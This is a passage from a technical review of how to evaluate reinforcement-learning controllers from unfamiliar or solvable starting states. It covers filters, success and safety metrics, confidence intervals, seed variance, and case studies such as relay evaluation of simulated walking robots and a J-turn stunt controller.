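A grid tests every combination of a few fixed values per variable, so the results map where the policy fails in each direction. But at ten values per variable, the pole's four variables require 10,000 rollouts and the quadcopter's twelve require a trillion. Testers can instead vary two variables at a time and leave the rest at their usual values. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, which require 6,600 rollouts at ten values per variable. These pairwise tests miss failures that occur only when three or more variables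 have unusual values, and any grid can miss a failure region narrower than its spacing.

### Changing one thing at a time

Drawing every variable independently can also produce physically impossible states, such as a robot with its foot below the floor. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, found this problem in much of the work on automated testing. Methods that alter test cases often use hand-written rules to keep them realistic.

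One way to limit the problem is to change a single component of a normal start. Witty and colleagues did this in their video game by moving the player, shifting one enemy along its path, removing enemies, adding a stretch of track, or marking stretches as already covered. If the agent fails, the tester knows which change caused it.

Even a single change can have side effects. Ide and colleagues moved the target object in ten robot tasks. In three of them, one of the shifts put the object against its neighbour, and the simulator pushed one of the two away as the scene settled, so the robot faced a scene the testers had not specified. Testing one change at a time also leaves out combinations, so a policy can pass every test and still fail when two changes occur together.

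### Taking starts from the middle of a run

A state that a robot has already reached must be physically possible. Witty and colleagues collected states reached during play. They let the agent play normally and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, and they also took states from games played by four people and by other trained agents. The tested agent then had to continue from these states.

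These starts resemble situations the tested agent may meet, but they differ from the states it usually visits in many ways at once, so testers can't tell which difference caused a failure. The starts may also not be new to the tested agent, since its states overlap with the other agent's if the two play similarly. Witty and colleagues warn testers to check for this.

Testers have to recreate a mid-task state to start several policies from it. *RoboRecover* does this by resetting the simulator and replaying the recorded actions up to the chosen moment. Small errors can build up during the replay, so *RoboRecover* accepts it only if the gripper and the objects end up within 2 mm of their recorded positions and the camera images nearly match.

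*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restores the simulator's saved state directly and checks that it exactly equals the original. This required copying positions and velocities, restoring the furniture layout, and working out the internal state of the gripper's controller from its preceding actions.

Where the states come from matters as much as how they are recreated. In the relay evaluation of Lan and colleagues, the states come from successful runs, which is evidence that some policy can succeed from them. States from failed runs are closer to real emergencies but lack this evidence. They can also disadvantage the policy that produced them. On one of the two platforms in *RoboRecover*, four policies recovered from only 15–20% of the states taken from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same states.

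### When no policy could succeed

Take a system with one state variable that changes by the rule

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where the push u can be at most 0.1 in either direction. A rollout succeeds if the policy brings x to zero. From x = 0.4, a full push in the right direction gives 0.38, then 0.356, and the system is on its way back. From x = 0.6, the same push gives 0.62, then 0.644, and the system escapes. The boundary is at 0.5, where the outward drift of 0.2x exactly equals the strongest push. No policy can recover from any start with |x| above 0.5.

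If a tester draws starts evenly from −1 to 1, half of them are unsolvable and a perfect policy scores 50%. A policy that scores 45% looks as if it fails more often than it succeeds, but it has solved 90% of the solvable starts. In general,

success rate = share of starts that are solvable × success rate on the solvable ones.

A tester who does not know what share of the starts can be solved can conclude very little about what share of those the policy solves. A score of 45% could mean that the policy solved anywhere from 45% to 100% of the solvable starts. A plot of success against distance can mislead for the same reason. In this system, every policy's success rate drops to zero beyond 0.5 because those starts cannot be solved, but the plot would look like a sudden failure to generalise.

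Whether a start is solvable also depends on the time limit. A start just inside 0.5 is solvable with enough steps, but the first pushes reduce x very slowly. If the episode lasts ten steps, even a perfect policy can reach zero only from starts up to about 0.42.

This is why Lan and colleagues rejected random states for their test of walking robots, since a robot that is already falling may be unable to recover. Leaving unsolvable starts in the test reduces the differences between policies' scores but doesn't change which policy scores higher, because every policy fails on those starts. In the example, the gap between the two policies shrinks from ten points to five.

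### Filters for solvable starts

Outside such small examples, the solvable set is usually unknown, so testers look for evidence that each start belongs to it. A common filter is to run a separate reference policy and keep the starts from which it succeeds, since its success shows that the start can be solved. The one-variable system shows how much this filter affects the score. A policy that never pushes harder than 0.08 can recover only from starts below 0.4, and one limited to 0.09 only from starts below 0.45. The table compares the 0.09 policy with a perfect policy.

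| Filter | Size of the starts kept, \|x\| | Score of the policy that pushes up to 0.09 | Score of a perfect policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 45% | 50% |
| Exact calculation | 0 to 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Reference policy that pushes up to 0.08 | 0 to 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Medium difficulty: one of two references succeeds, with pushes up to 0.08 and 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

The same policy scores 45%, 90%, 100% or 50%, depending only on the filter. A reference's success proves that a start is solvable, but its failure doesn't prove that the start is unsolvable. Filtering with the weak reference removes the starts that only a better policy could solve, so the test can no longer distinguish a good policy from a perfect one.

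Ide and colleagues measured this effect with real models. They kept a new object position only if their main reference model succeeded in at least 75% of the rollouts from it, which left 27 of 50 positions. Weaker reference models left fewer positions, and the weakest left none at that threshold. Stricter thresholds raised the tested models' scores. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, one model's score went from 16% to 36% and another's from 87% to 96%, partly because two of the ten tasks dropped out. Comparisons between models were much more stable. The same model stayed ahead in 90 of 92 combinations of model pair, reference and threshold.

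A reference can also fail for reasons unrelated to the starting state. Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of their altered games to see what score was attainable. Four of these agents reached 74% to 94% of the normal score, but the one trained with some enemies removed reached only 14%. Having fewer enemies should, if anything, make the game easier, so the low score probably reflects poor training. A tester who took it as the attainable score would set the standard far too low.

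If the tester keeps every start that at least one reference policy solves, using several policies is safer than using one, because adding a policy can only enlarge the set. *RoboRecover* instead uses its reference policies to select starts of medium difficulty. Four policies each make five attempts from a start, which is kept if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeed. The upper limit removes starts so easy that they don't distinguish the policies. The lower limit removes starts that may be unsolvable, but also any that only a better policy could solve.

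After this filtering, the success rate no longer estimates how often a policy would recover from a typical deviation. The four reference policies are also included in the final comparison, and the rule keeps only starts where their combined success rate in the selection attempts was between 10% and 90%. If testers used the same rule with much better policies to build a new set, those policies would again score in the middle. The scores are useful for comparing policies on one fixed set, but not for measuring progress between sets built with different references.

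### People, calculation and easier versions

A human operator can provide evidence that a starting state is solvable, regardless of how good current robot policies are. For *FailPoint-X*, one person took over the simulated robot at moments when a policy was starting to fail, and succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. The operator retried failed attempts from the same state, and completed the full set of ten starts for 240 of 245 failures. In one of the remaining cases, collection stopped after two attempts from the same start ran out of time, which does not prove that the start was unsolvable.

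The operator worked only on the failures set aside for training, so the evidence that the 384 test failures are recoverable is indirect and comes from other runs of the same tasks. The operator also had up to 90 seconds per attempt, while the policies had 60 seconds in the main test. The extra time probably matters little, since nine in ten of the accepted recoveries took 37 seconds or less.

A person or program may also have information that the policy lacks. In one task, Ide and colleagues used a scripted controller that read exact positions from the simulator, and it succeeded in every rollout from 21 shifted positions. This proves that the robot can physically do the task from those positions, but not that it can do so using camera images alone, which is what matters if the policy has no other input.

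Exact calculation avoids these biases but needs a complete model of the system. In the one-variable example, a line of algebra is enough. For larger problems, Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Tappler and colleagues (2022) that searches for a solution to the task, backing up from dead ends, and then builds tests from the states where a wrong action can break a safety rule. The tester must be able to solve the task before testing begins, and the method is hard to apply when the environment behaves randomly.

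Another method in the same review, by Eniser and colleagues (2022), does not need a second policy. It takes a problem that the tested policy has already solved and makes it easier. If the policy fails the easier version, the failure must have been avoidable. In the one-variable system, a policy that recovers from 0.4 but not from 0.3 has a fault, because the same pushes leave a larger margin at 0.3. This argument holds only if the tester is right about which version is easier. On MountainCar, Packer and colleagues found that the settings they had considered extreme were often easier.

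## What should be measured and reported?

After running the policy from solvable starting states, a tester has to summarize hundreds or thousands of rollouts in a few numbers. The same rollouts can make a policy look reliable or useless, depending on which numbers the tester reports and how they define success.

### Return, success, violations and time to failure

Return is the most common measure because training already maximises it, but very different behaviour can produce the same average. In the cart-pole task, a policy earns 1 per step until the pole falls. An average return of 500 could mean that every rollout fails halfway through the 1,000 steps, or that half of them fail immediately and the rest last to the end. The success rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

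Time to failure, the number of steps before a rollout fails, matters because the success rate depends on episode length. The half-range policy from the earlier example, which does nothing when the state is beyond 0.5, fails after one step from 0.95 and after eight steps from 0.51. Its success rate on starts between −0.95 and 0.95 is 53%, but it would be 65% if episodes lasted only five steps, because the slower failures would not have happened yet. A rollout that reaches the time limit gives only a lower bound on its time to failure, so averaging only the failed rollouts underestimates the time to failure.

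The violation rate is the share of rollouts that break a safety limit. Many safety benchmarks instead report the average cost per episode, where each unsafe step adds to the cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, defines a safe policy as one whose expected cost stays below a threshold from every starting state. Its experiments, however, average the cost over 128 episodes and count the policy as safe if the result is below 25. A policy with a cost of 0 from 80% of starts and 100 from the other 20% would pass this test with an average of 20, but it would not meet the definition, because its cost is far over the limit from one start in five.

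Tail measures catch this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends that testers of safety-critical systems also report the worst case and the conditional value at risk,

CVaR_ρ(L) = E[L | L ≥ q_ρ(L)],

where L is a loss, such as the cost of an episode, and q_ρ is its ρ-quantile. With ρ = 0.9 this is roughly the average over the worst tenth of rollouts, which is 100 for the policy above. The worst case in a random sample is only the worst that the tester happened to find, and the true worst case may be much worse.

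The generalisation gap is performance inside the training region minus performance outside it. It should never be reported alone, because it hides the absolute level of performance. A policy that succeeds from 95% of starts inside the region and 60% outside has a gap of 35 points, while one that succeeds from 40% inside and 35% outside has a gap of only 5 points but is worse in both cases. Dividing by a baseline controller's result, as in the linear theory above, helps to compare different systems but also hides the absolute level.

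### How one average hides a boundary

Suppose a tester measures each start's distance r from the centre of the training region, which ends at r = 1, and spreads the test starts evenly from r = 0 to r = 2. The table shows three invented policies.

| Distance of the start | Sharp boundary at 1.6 | Gradual decline from 1.2 | Same failure rate everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
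| 1 to 1.25 | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 40% | 47% | 80% |
| 1.75 to 2 | 0% | 16% | 80% |
| All starts | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All three policies have the same pooled success rate. But an operator who can keep the system within a distance of 1.6 can rely on the first policy completely, and no such limit exists for the third. The first policy's pooled rate also depends on where the tester stops. It would be 100% for a test that ended at 1.5 and 40% for one that ended at 4.

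Even the table blurs the boundary between success and failure. Its 40% success rate between 1.5 and 1.75 combines starts below 1.6, which always succeed, with starts above 1.6, which never do, so a reader could mistake a sharp boundary for a zone of unreliable behaviour. Thinner shells would locate the boundary more precisely in one dimension, but with several state variables the tester also needs results by direction, as the quadcopter tests showed. The tester is trying to map something close to what control engineers call the region of attraction, the set of starts from which a controller reaches its target and stays there.

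An average success rate can also hide failures caused by conditions other than the starting state. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) reports that a PPO policy trained to land a simulated rocket succeeded in 96.656% of 100,000 episodes. The rate was about 99% in winds up to 0.6 units per frame but only 68.10% in the strongest winds, above 1.2, which occurred in just 3% of episodes and so barely affected the average. Starting distance mattered much less. Success fell from 97.24% for the nearest starts to 95.83% for the furthest, but all the starts came from the training range of 1,000 to 1,500 units from the pad. The evaluation therefore measures interpolation and doesn't show how the policy would perform from 1,600 units.

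### When a policy is safe because it barely moves

A car can have few collisions simply because it stands still. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran into this problem with a simulated racing car in *Seeing Before Colliding*. In each 1,000-step episode, the car incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle. They count a total above 25 as a violation and above 100 as a catastrophe.

One of their baselines was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that raises the penalty for unsafe steps whenever the cost exceeds its budget. They tested two training runs on held-out maps, with 20 rollouts each. Judged by the catastrophe rate alone, it was the safest method in the comparison, with only 2% of rollouts ending in catastrophe. Another measure, the violation rate, was 18%. But the average return was about 0.10, because the car made almost no progress along the track.

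Tetteh and Fleming's method adds a warning signal from an image model. On the same maps it had a catastrophe rate of 8% and the same violation rate, and they argue that the baseline's advantage reflects its inactivity. That may be true, but their method's average return on these maps was just 0.07 in their detailed results, so it barely moved either. Its return in training was much higher, at about 32, but the training reward includes a bonus for camera images that the image model rates as safe, which probably accounts for most of the difference. We can't tell from this test which method drives more safely, because neither moved much.

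Separate success and violation rates don't show how often a policy completes the task without violating a limit. If a policy completes the task in 60% of rollouts and violates a limit in 30%, the share that it completes safely could be anything from 30% to 60%. Testers can measure this share directly. They can also report violations per kilometre or per completed task, which makes an inactive policy easy to spot. When ranking methods, Tomilin and colleagues similarly count a method as the best on a task only if it has the highest reward among those that stay under the cost threshold.

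### A controller that fell from 90% to 17%

Results can depend strongly on both the test conditions and the definition of success, as a study of stunt driving shows. In a J-turn, a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) presents a controller for this manoeuvre, developed in a driving simulator. Its success rate was 90.11% with a sedan and 70.57% with a sports coupe, where success meant turning the car to within 10 degrees of the full 180.

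The controller is a schedule that fixes one command for each of five phases and the conditions for switching between them. The most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change in heading at which it starts to counter-steer. Language-model agents proposed a schedule, ran it in the simulator and revised it after each trial, always on dry asphalt and from the same starting state.

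Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, then tested the sedan's controller under conditions that its development had kept fixed. A trial passed only if it met two requirements:

- Completion: the heading changed by 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active.
- Recoverability: over the last half second before the controller handed back control, the car rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and its sideslip was at most 15 degrees. Sideslip is the angle between where the car points and where it is going.

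The experiment covered every combination of values for six variables once, for 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 simulated trials.

| Variable | Values | Share of trials that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | 0% at 0.5 s, 17.0% to 27.1% at the others |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, rain, fog | 20.1%, 20.1%, 22.6%, 4.9% |
| Reverse speed and heading at which phases switch | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s with 75, 90, 105 degrees | 0% to 56.2%, depending on the combination |
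| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Time the run continues afterwards | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7% to 17.2% |

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and 195 of those (16.9% of all trials) also met the recoverability requirement. It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271.

The simulation software's own, looser score measured the change in heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had finished. It allowed an error of up to 25 degrees as long as the simulator raised no collision flag. Of the 156 trials that succeeded by this score, only 80 passed the stricter test. Another 115 trials passed the stricter test but failed by the software's score, 73 of them because resetting the scene triggered false collision flags.

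The best combination by the looser score was to start steering at 18 m/s and counter-steer at 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. This combination tied with five others for the worst result on the stricter test, because none of its 96 trials completed the turn. The car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and drifted round to 180 after the controller had handed back control. A developer who relied on the looser score would have chosen this combination.

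The rocket evaluation has a similar weakness. Chowdhury and Joshi's definition of a successful landing limits the position and speed at touchdown but not the tilt, and one rocket counted as successful landed tilted at 50.71 degrees. They point out that the 96.656% success rate is not the rate of upright landings.

### What the J-turn result can support

Chandra Shekar and colleagues say the test conditions caused nearly all of the fall from 90.11%, because the completion rate alone, with the original tolerance of 10 degrees, is already down to 18.7%. But only some of these conditions are starting states. Weather changes the physics of the road, and the switching thresholds are part of the controller, so varying the thresholds amounts to testing twelve different controllers.

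The thresholds account for a large part of the fall. With the best combination, 54 of 96 trials passed. All 24 trials with the shortest wait failed, so 54 of the other 72 passed, or 75%. A quarter of those 72 were in fog. The fall for a well-chosen schedule is therefore much smaller than the headline figure, although still substantial.

The clearest evidence about starting states comes from the wait before starting. None of the 288 trials with a half-second wait passed, whatever the weather or thresholds. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was still settling on its suspension, so the schedule began from a state it had never been tuned for. The starting state may also partly explain the poor result in fog, because the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s in those trials. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting state from that of the fog.

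Language-model agents, rather than reinforcement learning, tuned this controller, so the study is better evidence about how to test controllers than about how well learned policies generalise. The 16.9% figure is a share of equally weighted grid points, not an estimate of how often the car would succeed on real roads.

A measure is also useful only if the simulator computes it correctly. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, both ended within 10 degrees of a half-turn, as the simulation predicted. But the simulated car's sideways acceleration was several times higher than the real car's. It reached about ten times what the friction between tyre and road allows, so a safety limit based on it would mean little.

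### How many rollouts are enough?

A success rate is an estimate of an average over some distribution of starts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit: the tester states the distribution, draws test environments from it, and looks for an interval that contains the true average with high probability. A common choice is the Wilson interval. If k of n rollouts succeed and p = k/n, its ends are

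(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for ten trials. Five successes give an interval from 24% to 76%, and even ten out of ten give 72% to 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks, which narrows the uncertainty to about 10 points either way when the success rate is near 50%. These numbers apply to each shell or grid cell that the tester wants to interpret, not to the test as a whole.

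A policy can pass a small test without failing and still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is f, it gets through n independent rollouts without failing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 40, this probability is still 5% when f is 7.2%, so after zero failures in 40 rollouts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. By the same reasoning, two successful turns with a real car rule out only success rates below about 22%.

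The rollouts also have to be independent. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 40 rollouts from one start all give the same result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, argues that claims about handling new objects should be judged by the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts. Claims about new starts should likewise be judged by the number of different starts. The J-turn grid has 1,152 trials, but time of day and the time after the manoeuvre made no difference, so it effectively covers 192 conditions, each with six nearly identical trials.

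### Comparing policies on the same starts

Some starts are harder than others for every policy. If two policies are run from different random starts, part of the difference between their scores comes from which starts each policy happened to get. Running both from the same starts removes this part.

Suppose policy A succeeds from 70 of 100 starts and policy B from 60. If the two sets of starts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to 23 points, so B could be the better policy. If both policies faced the same starts, and A solved everything that B solved plus ten more, the interval is about 4 to 16 points, which clearly favours A. Pairing doesn't always help this much. If A alone solved 25 starts and B alone solved 15, the difference is still 10 points, but the interval is about −2 to 22. A report should therefore give both success rates and the number of starts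 that each policy alone solved.

### Variation between training runs

More rollouts give a more precise score for one trained policy, but they don't measure how another policy trained with the same method would score. Training involves random initial weights and random exploration, so a second run can produce a different policy.

The rocket evaluation is an extreme case. With 100,000 episodes, the Wilson interval runs from 96.543% to 96.766%, less than a quarter of a percentage point wide. Chowdhury and Joshi state that it covers only the one policy they trained. It doesn't show how often a policy from a second training run would land, which might be 99% of the time or 80%.

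Training the same robot policy with different random seeds can produce very different behavior. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, learned from the same 200 demonstrations with the same settings but different seeds. The robot arm failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes, respectively. These models learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because each run also collects different experience.

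Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the sources of variation separately. The study compared agents with and without memory in a small grid world, where each map fixes the walls and the positions of the agent and the objects. It used 30 training seeds for each type of agent, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and repeated the evaluation three times. For the difference between two agents trained with the same seed, the variance is

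V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / n_maps + σ²_noise / (n_maps × n_repeats).

The first term comes from differences between training runs, the second from differences in which maps each run does badly on, and the third from random actions during the test. Testing on more maps shrinks the second and third terms, and repeating the test on each map shrinks only the third. Only more training runs reduce the effect of the first. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, a tester needs about 7.85 × V/δ² pairs of training runs. In this task, about ten pairs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. Scoring each agent as having learned the task or not would have required about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variance in that score was evaluation noise.

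The figure of ten pairs comes from one small task and is not a general rule. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten training runs after finding that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that.

The word "seed" can be confusing because it refers both to the randomness in training and to the number that generates a test start. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, explicitly distinguishes the two. A new test seed also doesn't guarantee a new start. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive, a driving simulator, picks a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 scenarios, their "held-out" seeds 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. They raised the number of scenarios to 10,000, but by their own formula the same seeds still produce scenarios 0 to 19. The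 change may therefore have made the overlap less likely without removing it.

*Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), a second rocket paper, leaves such details unclear. Chowdhury and Joshi report 99.98% success for a new policy in a simulator without weather. They also retested an older policy, which landed in 68.31% of 100,000 episodes, compared with 84% of 100 in its original study. The Wilson interval for the original result is 76% to 90%, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. A change in starting positions could, but the paper describes them inconsistently. In one passage the older policy starts almost directly above the pad, and in another it fails because it has to cross a long distance. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 68.31% measures interpolation or extrapolation.

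### What a report should state

- The distribution of starting states in training and in the test, and the evidence that the test starts are new and solvable.
- Anything else that differs between training and test, such as physics, goals or controller settings.
- The exact criteria for success and safety, including the time limit and the period over which they apply.
- Success, violations and safe completions, separately for starts inside and outside the training region.
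- Success by distance and direction, along with the worst start found.
- The number of different starts, rollouts per start and training runs, and which of these sources of variation each interval covers.
- For comparisons, whether the policies faced the same starts, and how many starts only one of them solved.

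## How far do reinforcement-learning controllers generalise beyond the states they started from?

In published results, some controllers generalise very far beyond their starting states and others hardly at all. On a real cart, a learned controller recovered when its pole leaned about three times as far as at any training start. In simulation, controllers that could reliably make a two-legged humanoid run were tested on taking over from another controller partway through a run, and the humanoid fell in about four out of five attempts. The studies use different tasks, algorithms and measures, so we can't combine their numbers into one figure, but together they suggest what helps controllers generalise and what doesn't.

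### Wider starts for a throwing arm

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) limited the simulator's random seeds so that each agent trained from between 1 and 100 starting states. They then tested each agent on 100 new seeds.

With a pole on a cart, agents that observed the four state numbers needed only one training start to do as well from new starts as from the old one, but agents that observed images of the same cart did clearly worse from new starts. With a two-link pendulum, agents needed about ten training starts to do as well from new starts as from the ones used in training.

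Those new starts came from the simulator's usual range. To go beyond it, Zhang and colleagues used Thrower, a simulated arm that throws a ball at a box, and multiplied the starting state by up to 100 in the tests. The table shows their PPO agents' average returns, which are all negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Usual starts | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 100 |
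|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

The wider ranges contain the usual one, so each score includes starts from both inside and outside it. This hardly matters here, because even if only three variables varied, fewer than 1% of starts drawn from ranges five times as wide would fall inside the usual range.

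For agents trained on 100 seeds, multiplying the starting states by 20 makes almost no difference, and multiplying them by 100 worsens the return by about 18%. The number of training seeds has a much larger effect, but each seed also puts the box in a different place, so some of the benefit of more seeds comes from practice with more goals.

A multiplier is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar a start is. If the usual range of starts is tiny compared with the movements of a throw, the arm may pass through states 20 times further out in every episode. Errors in the observations, which disturb the agent at every step rather than only at the start, did more harm than unusual starts. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.2, the return of the agents trained on 100 seeds fell from −49.8 to −93.7.

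### A game agent that stood still

Much smaller changes caused the video-game agent of Witty and colleagues to fail. The agent, a deep Q-network, received only the screen image as input. Every training game began in the same position, and the enemies moved on a fixed timetable, so the agent could score well by memorising one route.

When Witty and colleagues moved the player or marked stretches of track as already covered, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single stretch. Agents trained specifically on these two kinds of start reached 90% and 77% of the normal score, so both are solvable.

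The agent performed better when it took over a game that a person or another agent had already played for 100 to 900 steps. Taking over from another agent, which Witty and colleagues called an "agent swap", is an early form of relay evaluation.

Longer training raised the agent's score in the normal game but slightly lowered its scores in the altered games. Starting each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled its reward in the altered games.

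### Does a high training score predict robustness?

Zhao and colleagues also found a conflict between training scores and robustness. They compared seven variants of PPO on five simulated systems, including a pendulum, a hopping robot and a walking robot. In each test they added one of four disturbances: errors in the observations, errors in the actions, physics that fluctuated at every step, or physics that changed between episodes.

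In 18 of the 20 combinations of system and disturbance, variants with higher training returns tended to have lower test returns. The correlations between training and test returns ranged from −0.95 to 0.32. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 20 reached that threshold. The overall pattern is therefore stronger evidence than any single correlation.

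Zhao and colleagues showed that the controller with the best training score may be a poor choice for a noisy or changing environment. They drew the starting states from the same distribution in training and testing, so their results don't measure extrapolation to starting states outside that distribution.

### How relay evaluation works

Lan and colleagues' relay evaluation is the largest of these studies of unfamiliar states. In it, the tested agent takes over partway through a successful run by another agent, which they call a stranger.

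They define a state s as controllable if there is a run of T steps such that:

- the run passes through s at some step t,
- its total reward is high, and
- t ≤ T − L, so that at least L steps of the run remain.

Every controllable state is solvable, but a state that a policy could recover from isn't controllable in this sense if no run can reach it from the normal starts.

Lan and colleagues used four simulated robots. Humanoid has two legs and a full upper body, Walker2d has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, Hopper has one leg, and Ant has four. For each robot they trained ten agents with each of four methods, 160 agents in total:

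- PPO.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.
- Twin delayed DDPG (TD3), which also learns from stored experience.
- A version of PPO trained to tolerate small, deliberately harmful errors in its observations.

Each agent then served as a stranger for all the others with the same body. Lan and colleagues ran each stranger 200 times, kept the 100 runs with the highest returns, and drew five states from each. The test agent took over from each of these 500 states. It passed if it kept going for L = 500 steps and failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot had fallen. Lan and colleagues left out HalfCheetah because its simulator doesn't end the episode after a fall.

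### Most agents fall when they take over

The table gives the failure rates. Each range covers states from strangers trained with the four methods. The reference rate is how often the strangers themselves failed from those same states.

| Robot | Reference rate | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO trained against observation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.1–3.9% | 34–84% | 61–96% | 78–93% | 63–77% |
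| Walker2d | 0–0.8% | 15–27% | 25–37% | 70–87% | 75–89% |
| Hopper | 0–0.9% | 24–33% | 20–44% | 57–70% | 37–44% |
| Ant | 0.6–1.3% | 2–3% | 8–10% | 3–4% | 3–4% |

PPO agents for Humanoid failed from 81.6% of the states produced by other PPO agents, compared with a reference rate of 3.9%. The agents had the same body, algorithm and training starts, and differed only in their random seeds. Each of ten agents took over from nine others at 500 states each, which makes 45,000 trials but is still evidence about only ten trained agents.

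Failure rates varied widely between pairs of agents, even when both used the same algorithm. SAC agents for Humanoid failed on average when started from 38.0% of other SAC agents' states, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points. We therefore can't predict from the algorithm alone whether an agent will succeed from another agent's states.

SAC had the lowest failure rates in most comparisons. Lan and colleagues think this is probably because its reward for varied actions makes it explore more. But the SAC and TD3 agents trained for three million steps and the PPO agents for only one million, so it's unclear how much of SAC's advantage over PPO is due to the algorithm and how much to the longer training.

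### Why the agents fall

Each Humanoid agent runs in its own fixed posture, so an agent that takes over from another agent has to change the robot's posture without losing balance. Lan and colleagues watched the agents in the simulator and concluded that those that pass the test can do this, even from postures they haven't encountered before.

The returns support this account. When SAC agents succeeded from other SAC agents' states in Humanoid, they earned an average of 2,733 over the next 500 steps, almost the same as the strangers' 2,743. When they failed, they earned only 319, about a ninth of what the strangers earned from the same states. The agents therefore either went back to running normally or fell soon after taking over. Hopper agents usually lasted longer before failing and earned about half the strangers' return.

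The most difficult Humanoid states came from agents trained against observation errors. SAC agents failed from 84% of these states and TD3 agents from 96%, although the agents that produced the states failed from only 0.1%. The agents that produced them also had the highest returns, which may mean that they ran faster and left less time to correct the posture. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

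Training against observation errors had mixed effects. On states produced by ordinary PPO agents, it lowered PPO's failure rate from 82% to 63% in Humanoid and from 57% to 37% in Hopper, but in Walker2d the rate rose slightly, from 70% to 75%. This training prepares an agent for small errors in its observations, but a state taken from another agent can put it in a posture very different from any in its own runs.

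Lan and colleagues also tested whether the agents fail because they lose their early experience. SAC normally stores its latest one million steps, so they trained new agents that kept all three million. When these agents started from other SAC agents' states, the failure rate fell only from 38% to 34% in Humanoid and rose from 27% to 41% in Walker2d. A larger store of experience had kept agents from forgetting in the small grid worlds of the policy-confounding experiments, but it was not enough in these robots. Restarting training episodes from the agent's own earlier states worked much better.

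### Can the agent predict its own failure?

SAC learns an estimate of the reward it will collect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Lan and colleagues compared these estimates between states from which the agents later failed and those from which they succeeded. The table gives the average estimates, with their reported spread, for states from other SAC agents.

| Robot | Agent's own states | Stranger's states, success | Stranger's states, failure |
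|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 ± 21 | 305 ± 182 | 103 ± 136 |
| Walker2d | 522 ± 73 | 394 ± 112 | 298 ± 135 |
| Hopper | 363 ± 20 | 355 ± 29 | 337 ± 47 |

The estimates are lower on unfamiliar states and lowest on those that lead to failure, but the groups overlap. If the spreads describe individual states and are roughly bell-shaped, a random failure state would have a lower estimate than a random success state about 81% of the time in Humanoid and 63% in Hopper, compared with 50% by chance. An alarm based on these estimates would therefore miss many failures or raise many false alarms, especially in Hopper.

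The estimates in Humanoid are also too low for many successful runs. In these runs, the agents went on to earn almost as much as the strangers, but their estimates for the strangers' states were only about half of those for their own.

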